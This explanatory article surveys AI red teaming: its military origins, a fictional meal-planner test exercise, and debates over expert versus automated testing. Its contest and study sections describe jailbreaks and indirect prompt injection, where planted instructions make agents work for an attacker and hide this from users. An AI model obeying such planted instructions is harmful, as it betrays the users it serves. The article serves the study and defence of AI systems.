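# AI red teaming and its participatory alternatives

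## What AI red teaming is and how an exercise runs

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by acting as its adversary to find the ways it fails. A tester, or a program doing a tester's work, tries to make the system do something its developer does not want, such as insulting a user, leaking a private document, giving dangerous advice or taking an action nobody authorised. Most of this work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request (a "prompt"). The main focus is large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use the findings to decide whether a system is ready for release and to strengthen its safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful output or actions. By 2024 every major model developer claimed to do some form of red teaming, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024),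 a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term. Some of an army's own people played the enemy and looked for weak points in its plans. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question assumptions and argue the contrary case. The term therefore already had two senses before it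 was applied to AI, imitating an enemy and criticising one's own side's thinking.

Computer security mainly adopted the first. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, pioneered red teams that attacked classified systems to see whether an intruder could get in. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. Success was easy to recognise because the team either obtained the file or administrator's password it was after or did not.

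With generative AI, red teamers began looking for undesirable answers rather than ways to break into a system. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) to "make the AI behave badly" by typing into a chat window. Over eight months, the researchers collected nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers.

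A language model may answer a question well nine times and badly the tenth, so the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, uses statistical thresholds instead of the pass or fail result of a break-in. The "adversary" may also be a user who means no harm. Ofcom includes ordinary use among the situations worth testing, and cites Google's AI Overview search feature, which told users that eating rocks can be healthy. Weaknesses in AI models are also harder to repair. A programmer can often close a conventional security hole with a small code change, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out.

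### One exercise, step by step

The current general handbook is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out on 20 October. It divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The sequence comes from computer security, and AI testers have tended to skip the start of it. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams, none of which reported any pre-engagement work, scanning or vulnerability analysis. (The 69 papers on conventional red teams had the opposite gap: in none of them did the team attack an AI component.)

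Suppose a supermarket chain is about to release a meal planner. This chatbot reads a household's profile (ages, allergies, budget), picks recipes from a database that customers can add to, and writes a menu and shopping list for the week. The chain and all its figures are fictitious.

The chain first sets the scope of the exercise. The target system, meaning everything under test, includes the language model that the chain rents from a supplier, the chain's own instructions to the model, the recipe database, the planner's memory of past weeks, and a filter that blocks recipes containing a declared allergen. The chain prefers a targeted exercise, limited to food advice that could make somebody ill, to an open-ended one, which would look for harm of any kind.

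That decision already determines much of the exercise's coverage, meaning the range of possible harms it explores. The wording of the testers' instructions also matters, and Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They rewrote five real instruction sheets to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. The vaguest and the most specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Worked examples were associated with more successful attacks, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Because the attacker was a program, the result applies to human testers only by analogy, but it is a reason to treat the instruction sheet as part of the method.

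The team next writes a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what they want and what resources they have. For the meal planner, the person most likely to cause harm is a tired parent with a small budget who types in a hurry. Another is a prankster who submits recipes to the database. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which breaks an exercise into fifteen steps, recommends describing users this way and then concentrating on attacks that are likely to succeed or would do great damage. The chain's team ends up with 40 attack goals, including a menu that leaves cooked rice on the counter overnight and a dish with nuts for a child whose profile lists a nut allergy.

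To pursue these goals, the chain hires two security testers. It adds a food-safety scientist and a dietitian because a security tester may not know, for example, that rice is the risky ingredient in fried rice. The product manager supplies system diagrams and test accounts but leaves the attacks to the testers, because the Japanese institute wants to protect their independence.

How much the testers may see is a separate decision. In black-box testing they know only what an outsider knows, while in white-box testing they also see the system's design and internals. The chain can show them the filter and the database, which it wrote itself, but not the internals of the model it rents. The team works on a staging copy so that no customer receives a bad menu, although the copy may behave differently from the live service. Both sides then agree on rules of engagement: what the testers may touch,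 when they must stop, and whom they must call immediately about an urgent finding.

Before attacking, the testers study the planner and map every place where text can enter it: the chat box, the profile, the recipes, and the memory. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the OWASP manual, says this map turns a system's architecture into a test plan. A tool then sends stored questions in bulk, and people follow up on whatever looks promising. The Japan AI Safety Institute favours this order because automated tools are quick but struggle with attacks that nobody has prepared in advance.

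The testers hold ten conversations for each goal. When a tester asks whether cooked rice keeps overnight on the counter, the planner answers correctly. When a tester asks for the cheapest possible week with no waste, the planner sometimes builds the menu around rice left out overnight. The allergen filter works on recipes but does not cover the chat, so when a tester mentions that the shop has run out of sunflower seeds, the planner suggests cashews. In the persistence phase, the testers check whether a failure continues after the conversation ends. The cashew failure does, because the planner has stored cashews as a preference and puts them on next week's shopping list.

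A judge then decides which attempts succeeded. In automated red teaming, the judge is typically a model too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists it as one of three components, along with the attack model and the target model. The chain has a language model check all 400 conversations against a written rule, and the model marks nine of the 40 goals as achieved. The food scientist rereads those and rejects three because the rice had only cooled for half an hour before going into the fridge. The Japan AI Safety Institute says automated scans produce many false positives like these and wants experts to check them by hand.

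The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, so six goals out of 40 gives 15 percent. Ofcom defines the rate over prompts instead. If 12 of the 400 conversations went wrong, counting single attempts would give 3 percent for the same exercise, so a reported rate needs to include its denominator. The rate also doesn't rank the findings. The team does that in the impact phase, and ranks the cashew fault above the rice fault because it could kill a customer, even though fewer customers would encounter it.

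The report records the date, the starting conditions, the scenarios, the actual prompts and answers, why each successful attack was counted as a success, and whether the chain's own monitoring noticed anything. As the Japanese institute advises, it also lists high-risk scenarios that the team chose not to run. The product manager then adds what each fault would mean for the business and proposes remedies.

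Some problems are harder to fix than others. Extending the allergen filter to the chat is an ordinary programming job, but the rice advice comes from the rented model, which the chain cannot retrain. The chain instead adds a second filter on storage times and a standing instruction to the model, and accepts that neither is certain to work. Experts told Ofcom that companies eager to launch may skip the repair step.

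In the last step, the retest, the team repeats each conversation that failed many times, because the answers vary, and checks that the new filter has not made the planner refuse to suggest rice at all. NeuralTrust says the manual's final phase turns each successful attack into a regression test, a check that runs again whenever the software changes. A new model version from the supplier or a change to the chain's own instructions would justify another round.

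### Benchmarks, penetration tests, audits and bug bounties

A benchmark gives every model the same predetermined prompts and scores the answers, usually by machine. The industry group MLCommons released one in 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. A food-safety benchmark could rank every meal planner on the market, which a red-team exercise cannot do because its testers change their questions as they learn. But the benchmark would probably miss the cashews, because its prompts are fixed in advance.

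A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. It might check, for example, whether a stranger could steal customers' addresses. Security red teaming grew out of such tests and has a wider scope. Majumdar and colleagues describe exercises that also include entering buildings and deceiving staff.

An audit measures a system against existing requirements, which *Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, calls "a normative framework". If the framework requires an allergen filter and the meal planner has one, the planner passes that requirement even if the filter lets cashews through.

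In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for faults and pays them for each one they find. A company can also run a red-team exercise this way. Snap, which owns Snapchat, offered bounties through the firm HackerOne to people who could get its image tools to produce forbidden pictures, starting from about a hundred descriptions. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team who was surprised that many participants knew little about AI and still got past the filters.

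### A disputed word

These boundaries are less clear in practice. Sinha and colleagues define red teaming by its imitation of real adversaries, who take the easiest way in, whether through the AI model or the ordinary software around it. They conclude that AI red teaming is a branch of security red teaming and should adopt its discipline. They also note the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

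CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raised a related complaint after a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. It argued that coaxing bad answers out of a chatbot is more like stress testing than an attack, and that it leaves out security problems such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data. Majumdar and colleagues, by contrast, argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and that testing a finished model doesn't serve that purpose. A red team in their sense would have asked the supermarket, before anyone wrote any code, whether a chatbot should be advising allergic households at all. The history they give only partly supports this, since the Prussian game and the early security teams imitated enemies, and the school of contrarian thinking came later.

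Practitioners also define red teaming differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' systems described it as simulated attack aimed at technical risks. Other participants emphasized searching for harmful content, and one compared the work to moderating internet content. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets and found that professional background shaped whether they saw the task as exploration or classification.

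Published work is no more uniform. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the expertise expected of testers and the time allowed (from thirty minutes to two weeks). Two exercises that test the same system for the same class of harm might otherwise have almost nothing in common. An international standard may reduce this variation. The scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a project that dates from April 2025, begins with definitions and terminology. For now, readers learn little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a product unless the company also says who attacked what, with which instructions and what access, and how the judge counted successful attacks.

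People who agree that AI systems need testing disagree about who should do it and when. Advocates of expert testing want specialists to attack a system before the public can use it. Advocates of automation argue that people are too slow and too few, and want programs to generate many attacks and repeat them whenever the system changes. Critics of both approaches argue that they turn safety into a one-off technical exercise and let the developer decide what counts as harm. Supporters of public and community red teaming want to bring in outsiders, especially people the system is likely to hurt. Others prefer to collect users' reports after release, arguing that some failures appear only once people rely on a system in their daily lives.

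## The case for expert red teaming before release

Most advocates of expert testing work for developers, security companies or government testing institutes. They argue that anyone can recognize an insult from a chatbot, but far fewer people can tell whether its advice on growing a pathogen would work, and developers would rather learn that from a biologist they hire before release than from news reports afterward. They also argue that some findings are too dangerous to publish, that faults are easiest to fix before release, and that testers who adapt their attacks find faults that a fixed list of questions misses.

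### Recognising a severe harm

Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers is a useful starting point because its testers were not specialists. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked them to hold short conversations with an assistant and pick the more harmful of the two answers it offered at each turn. The answers came from one of twelve models, which comprised three sizes in four versions each: a plain model; one prompted with 14 examples of good behaviour; one that drafted 16 answers and showed only the two that a scoring program rated least harmful; and one trained by reinforcement learning to score well on the same program.

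In a test of 38,961 attacks, larger models trained by reinforcement learning were harder to attack successfully than smaller ones. Models that discarded their worst drafts were the hardest to attack overall, though often because they gave evasive answers.

The crowdworkers elicited plenty of hate speech, discrimination and incitement to violence. Some also asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, but Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether the people rating the answers knew enough chemistry to judge if the instructions would work. The researchers also saw no attempts to get the models to write malicious code, although the training data included computer code. They thought a group with more domain experts might have tried this, and suggested asking specialist organisations to test such subjects.

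OpenAI began using outside experts in 2022 to test its image generator DALL-E 2. It used more than 50 for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. Scientists later assessed how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. OpenAI wants such testers to judge whether a model makes dangerous work faster, cheaper, more accurate or possible with less training, which is harder than judging whether an answer sounds alarming.

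*Red-teaming*, a practitioner's essay, distinguishes between testing whether a model's safeguards work, for example whether it refuses to explain how to make the nerve agent sarin, and testing what the model could tell someone who got past them. A security tester can do the first, but it takes a chemist to judge whether the model's answer about sarin is correct.

Microsoft came to a similar view after testing many more products. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team uses language models to judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but it found them less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and had to call in specialists for several operations. It also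 tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including a bereaved user and one who spoke of self-harm. It began writing guidelines for those tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, because testers need a way to tell clumsy answers from dangerous ones.

Even a specialist may not be able to tell whether a laboratory protocol written by a model would work just by reading it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced systems, scores such protocols on a ten-point scale. It then checked some of the scores by having the protocols tried in a real laboratory, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

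The same institute's results also show a weakness in the argument from expertise. On its open-ended chemistry and biology questions, the best models now beat people with PhDs by up to 60 percent. Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need more and more knowledge, and an expert who knows less than the model about a narrow point is an unreliable judge of it. This makes laboratory checks more valuable, but it doesn't justify going back to untrained raters.

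Expertise helps less with harms that are matters of opinion. Training in chemistry, for example, would not help reviewers agree on whether a remark is insulting. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 of the Anthropic conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker about which attacks had succeeded was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

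### Keeping dangerous findings private

The record of a successful attack can also serve as instructions for repeating it. Ahmad and colleagues call this an information hazard. If testers publish a new jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), they may help people who would not have found it themselves. OpenAI therefore wants strict control over who sees such results.

Anthropic published its 2022 red-team data even though Ganguli and colleagues recognised that somebody could use the attacks to train a more harmful model. They judged that the benefit to other researchers outweighed this risk, and they removed what looked like personal details before release. Most of the material was offensive rather than technically useful to a criminal, so the decision to publish was easier than it would be for a working attack on a current system.

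Testers have since become more guarded. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large attack contest whose organisers went further. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the complete set to the British and American government institutes. The public received the test environment and 95 attacks on one open model, Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model. This arrangement would suit a small vetted team better than a crowd, because 464 members of the public had written the attacks.

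Ganguli and colleagues saw early that secrecy has drawbacks. Red-team data can embarrass the organisation that collected it, so most organisations have strong reasons to keep it private whether or not it is dangerous. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an organisation withheld data because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. *Red-teaming* accepts that much of this work must stay confidential, but suggests that testers are probably spending time on problems that others have already solved. Giving the full results to a government institute partly addresses the secrecy problem, because someone other than the developer can then check them, but it does little to help a small company learn from others' mistakes.

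### Repairing faults before release

If testers find a flaw before release, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the launch before any customer is harmed. Outside testers of DALL-E found a class of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used recordings from the testing to build safeguards and a test that detects when the model strays from its assigned voice.

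Microsoft prefers several rounds of attack and repair to a single inspection, and used such "break-fix cycles" on its Phi-3 language models. Some of the faults its testers find are ordinary software flaws. In one video-processing product, an outdated component could let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network, without changing the AI model.

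Choosing when to test a model is difficult, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-off for OpenAI's models. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal what the model is capable of while there is still time to influence training, but the findings may be out of date by launch. A nearly finished version has most of its safeguards but may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service. The complete system is available to test only after release, when people are already using it.

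These examples support early repair but don't show that it is cheapest, because neither OpenAI's account nor Microsoft's compares the cost of fixing a fault before and after launch. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can add a filter at any time, so its case for testing early rests mainly on the harm users might suffer before the filter is added.

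### Attackers who adapt

The Anthropic study showed the weakness of fixed tests. Earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that giving a model examples of good behaviour made it much less toxic. But against live attackers, models given those examples did no better than models without them. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that the fixed prompts were less hostile than a person who could respond to what the model had just said.

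A later experiment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the difference more directly. AI agents are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. CAISI tested an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated workplaces. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time.

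Red teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then designed attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on those unseen tasks. The new attacks also worked in three settings they weren't designed for, including a simulated bank. On five selected tasks, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. The experiment covers a single model from 2024, but a developer who had relied on the 11 percent figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

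The largest body of evidence comes from a public contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the Arena, a website where the security company Gray Swan pays people to attack AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios in which an agent had a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one scenario, the attacker's goal was to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun, even though its instructions gave the customer's age as 14. UK AISI and several leading developers sponsored the contest, and the developers entered some models they had not yet released. Automated judges made the first rulings, and contestants could appeal to human experts from the British and American institutes.

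In one red-teaming contest with $171,800 in prizes, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to violate policies. Roughly 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, producing over 62,000 violations, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour tested. The organisers report a higher average of 12.7 percent because they count user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organisers then tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

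The follow-up contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe was harder because the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the contest, so the attackers did not appear to be running out of ideas. But they had more information about each agent than a real attacker usually would, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

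CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that, in the same contest, attacks that beat the best-defended models often worked on weaker ones, while attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. A developer therefore has good reason to have its most skilled testers attack its best-defended model, since what they find is likely to matter for other models too.

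These contests, which anyone could enter, are better evidence for the value of skill and persistence than for the value of credentials. In the follow-up contest, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, and in the 2022 study, about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers made some 80 percent of the attacks. The most successful attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Breaking through a safeguard takes different skills from judging how dangerous the blocked material is, and people who can do one may well be unable to do the other.

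### Stronger models and fewer able testers

Expert testers still find faults, but some models now take much more effort to break. UK AISI's December 2025 report compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested, but Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

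Gray Swan has changed its Arena in response. When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Models have since become harder to jailbreak, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he thinks it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep them interested.

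The relaunched site opened on 20 October 2026. It offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites its best performers to work on commercial tests. Its opening contest had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. These contests are much closer to the traditional expert team, because they admit only vetted testers who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

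In November, Scale, another company that tests models for developers, businesses and public bodies, published *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). It reports how six models responded to 1,849 human-written prompts in September. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44 percent of the prompts. All the closed models from leading developers stayed under 16 percent, and the two best stayed under 1 percent.

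That is a real but limited achievement for the two best models. Each prompt got a single reply, and the prompts did not change in response to it. CAISI's experiment showed the weaknesses of this kind of test, and a persistent attacker might succeed much more than 1 percent of the time. Scale itself recommends a further stage in which the model works as a coding agent and cybersecurity experts judge whether what it has built is dangerous. The 44 percent figure also shows that, however well one company tests its own model, an attacker can turn to a more permissive one.

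Oathout and colleagues also treat a refusal as a failure when the request was legitimate. Most people who ask an AI model for security help are developers, students or defenders, and they need many of the same tools as criminals. Scale's graders therefore score the request before they read the answer. A working vulnerability scanner counts as a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user had named a target. Scale argues for hiring security experts because making this distinction requires their knowledge.

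Both companies have a commercial interest in these conclusions. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page advertises automated attack software and a monitoring product alongside the Arena, and the company benefits from a shortage of skilled attackers because it can supply them. The government results are better evidence that skilled testing still matters, since neither institute sells testing services.

### Do hired experts share the developer's blind spots?

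Critics object that a developer that chooses, briefs and pays the experts is likely to hear about the problems it already had in mind. OpenAI's account gives this objection some support. The company's own staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the model best. Outside testers may also have research or business interests that benefit from early access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Ahmad and colleagues list this benefit as a problem of fairness to competitors, but it also bears on the testers' independence.

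The defenders reply that a developer should bring in more outsiders from more places. Ahmad and colleagues say that external testers can add subjects to test once they start work, and bring knowledge of regional politics, law or medicine that the staff lack. Microsoft's experience with languages shows why this knowledge matters. Its team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not assume that the same would hold for languages with less training data, and they pointed out that translation alone is not enough, because what counts as harmful varies with politics and culture.

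In July 2026 Microsoft put this reply into practice with a programme called the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announced gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft now concedes much of the critics' point, saying that many of the most serious failures require expertise that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

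Microsoft's gifts come without conditions, so that the laboratories can pursue their own questions rather than the company's product needs. But the gifts are small. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, which would not pay one researcher for a year. At least one recipient also had ties to Microsoft. According to the University of Washington (2026), Emily Tseng, the head of its chosen laboratory, had just finished a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work. She leads only one of the 18 laboratories, and someone who knows a company from the inside may be its sharpest critic. Still, the programme is meant to reach beyond Microsoft's usual circle, so it will have to recruit well outside that circle.

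Bringing in more outsiders can supply knowledge that a developer lacks, such as a language, a branch of chemistry or the customs of a particular country, but it does not change who decides what counts as a failure or whether a failure should delay a launch. At Microsoft, the red team finds risks and the product teams decide on the remedies. Government institutes are more independent, since they can choose their own tests and are not paid by the developer. Ahmad and colleagues accept that expert testing cannot settle these questions by itself. They want people outside the company to set the thresholds for acceptable risk, and they want developers to be held accountable for the risks that testers find. They also want more work on bringing the public's views into decisions about how models should behave.

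## The case for automating red teaming and repeating it

A team of experts tests one version of a system, but the supermarket chain's staff may rewrite the meal planner's instructions twice in an afternoon. Advocates of automation want red teaming to be cheap enough to repeat after every such change. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), who work for the IT services company Infosys, argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that red teaming "cannot be a one-time endeavor" and has to be repeated, especially when an application's structure changes. They add that updates and further training keep shifting the line between what a model will and won't do. They would have programs do most of the testing and keep human experts for the most complex or novel attacks.

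### How the loop works

One model, the attacker, writes a test input, the target system answers it, and another model, the judge, scores the answer against a description of harm. The program then saves part of the attempt, such as the input, to guide the next one. It can repeat this thousands of times without anyone typing a prompt. Srivastava and colleagues suggest using an older model as the attacker, because recent ones often refuse to write hostile prompts, and a newer one as the judge, because judging requires a better understanding of context.

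Perez, Huang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, built an early version of the loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They worried about what people forget to test. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into writing racist and sexual posts, and the company admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted with the start of a list of questions to ask someone, and it generated half a million different questions. The judge, a smaller version of Gopher trained to recognise offensive language, marked 3.7 percent of the chatbot's replies as offensive, a total of 18,444. Only 2.3 percent of the attacker's questions were offensive, compared with 36 percent of the questions that paid human adversaries had written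 for an earlier dataset. The attacker therefore found innocent-looking questions that the human adversaries had tended to overlook.

Perez and colleagues could also make the attacker test for a new kind of harm by rewriting its prompt, which typically took a few minutes. They found that the chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own, recited private material from its training data, and spoke more offensively about some groups of people than others.

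### Many copies of one fault

The researchers then tried to raise the success rate. Showing the attacker some of its earlier successes as examples led it to provoke offensive replies more often, with little loss of variety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker more when the judge rated the reply as more offensive, raised the rate above 40 percent. But 78 percent of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", and most of the gain came from repeatedly asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

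A reward for success alone favours an attacker that repeats its most effective question over one that finds more faults. Suppose that one question about leftover rice makes the meal planner fail four times in ten, and one about nut substitutes makes it fail once in ten. An attacker that uses only the rice question will succeed about 40 times in 100 attempts. One that divides its attempts equally between the two questions will succeed about 25 times, although it has found two faults instead of one.

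*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies two causes. Training for success pushes the attacker towards always giving its single best answer, and nothing in its reward favours a test it hasn't tried. Perez and colleagues had included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which preserved some variety, but such a penalty doesn't reward new tests either. The 2024 method therefore adds novelty to the reward:

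reward = harm score + (λ₁ × novelty₁) + (λ₂ × novelty₂) + … − drift penalty

Each novelty term uses a different measure of how much the new input differs from earlier ones, and its λ sets that term's weight. The rice question gets a large bonus the first time and a smaller one with each repetition, until the nut question scores higher.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past outputs can encourage variety early in training but later lose their effect. It also argues that seeking the highest harm scores makes an attacker overlook subtler failures.

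Automated attackers rewarded only for success can still lose variety. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other in three separate runs of 12 rounds, and rewarded the attacker only for success. The average difference in meaning and wording among attacks written for the same goal fell by 37 to 39 percent. Meanwhile, the share of goals that the attacker achieved at the first attempt rose from 4 percent or less to between 58 and 85 percent. A developer watching only the success rate would have thought the testing was improving, even though the defender was being trained on an increasingly narrow set of attacks.

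In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so an early check could have missed the decline. Part of the decline came from attacks getting longer, but among attacks of similar length, variety still fell by 28 to 32 percent. Tava used two fairly small open-weight models and decided when to stop after seeing interim results. The experiment is good evidence that variety can decline, but no run included a novelty reward, so it didn't test whether one would help.

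### What to keep between rounds

The simplest loops keep successful prompts and use them as examples for the next batch. This is quick, but it draws the search towards variations on whatever worked first.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) stores successful attacks in an archive that keeps different kinds apart. The method borrows from quality-diversity search, which looks for solutions that are each effective and differ from one another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the archive as a grid with, for example, kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a cell of the grid, and a model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. A second model then decides whether the new prompt is better than the one already in the cell. An attack that works for one kind of harm can often be adapted to a neighbouring one,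 so a success in one cell helps to fill others.

For the meal planner, the rows might be allergens, storage and undercooked meat, and the columns a tight budget, a rushed cook and a prankster's recipe. The rice attack can't displace the nut attack from the allergen row, however well it works. But if each cell holds only one prompt, it may hide several faults of the same type. *RainbowPlus* (2025) therefore keeps every prompt that scores above a set threshold, even when several belong in the same cell.

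A grid also lets testers measure coverage as the share of cells with a successful attack. But people choose the rows and columns, so a harm that nobody listed won't appear as an empty cell.

Other methods store strategies, which are general approaches such as pressing the planner for the lowest possible cost. A strategy can be applied to goals that no stored prompt mentions, but it doesn't record why it worked or when to expect it to fail.

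Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, argue that this omission matters most after an update. If an old attack fails on a new version, the weakness may be gone, or the attack may no longer fit that version. Their program records an explanation of each weakness, the condition that makes the weakness possible, and the evidence that would refute the explanation. For the cashew fault, the explanation might be that the planner doesn't check the family's profile when it suggests a substitute in the chat. If testers see the planner check the profile and suggest cashews anyway, that explanation is wrong. If it checks the profile and avoids nuts, the condition is gone, and the team knows why the old attack failed.

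The program has to generate its explanation before it designs the attack, so the explanation can't be made up afterwards. It accepts an explanation after at least three confirmations, one of them in a successful attack, provided that (confirmations + 1) ÷ (conclusive tests + 2) is at least 0.6. Three confirmations meet this threshold with one refutation (4 ÷ 6, or 0.67) but not with two (4 ÷ 7, or 0.57).

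Mao and colleagues tested the method on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models. Attacks built from the stored explanations succeeded 47.0 percent of the time on average, with one attempt at each unseen task. The best rival method, which kept an attack program, succeeded 32.8 percent of the time.

Some of that lead came from the new method using stronger models for its research than its rivals did. When the researchers gave it the same model as most of the rivals and tested it on one target, it tied with the best rival on one set of tasks, led by one percentage point on another and led by almost 11 points on the third. The attacks published with the three sets of tasks, which needed no search, averaged about 37 percent across the main experiment. They beat every rival search method, though they had the advantage of having been written for those tasks.

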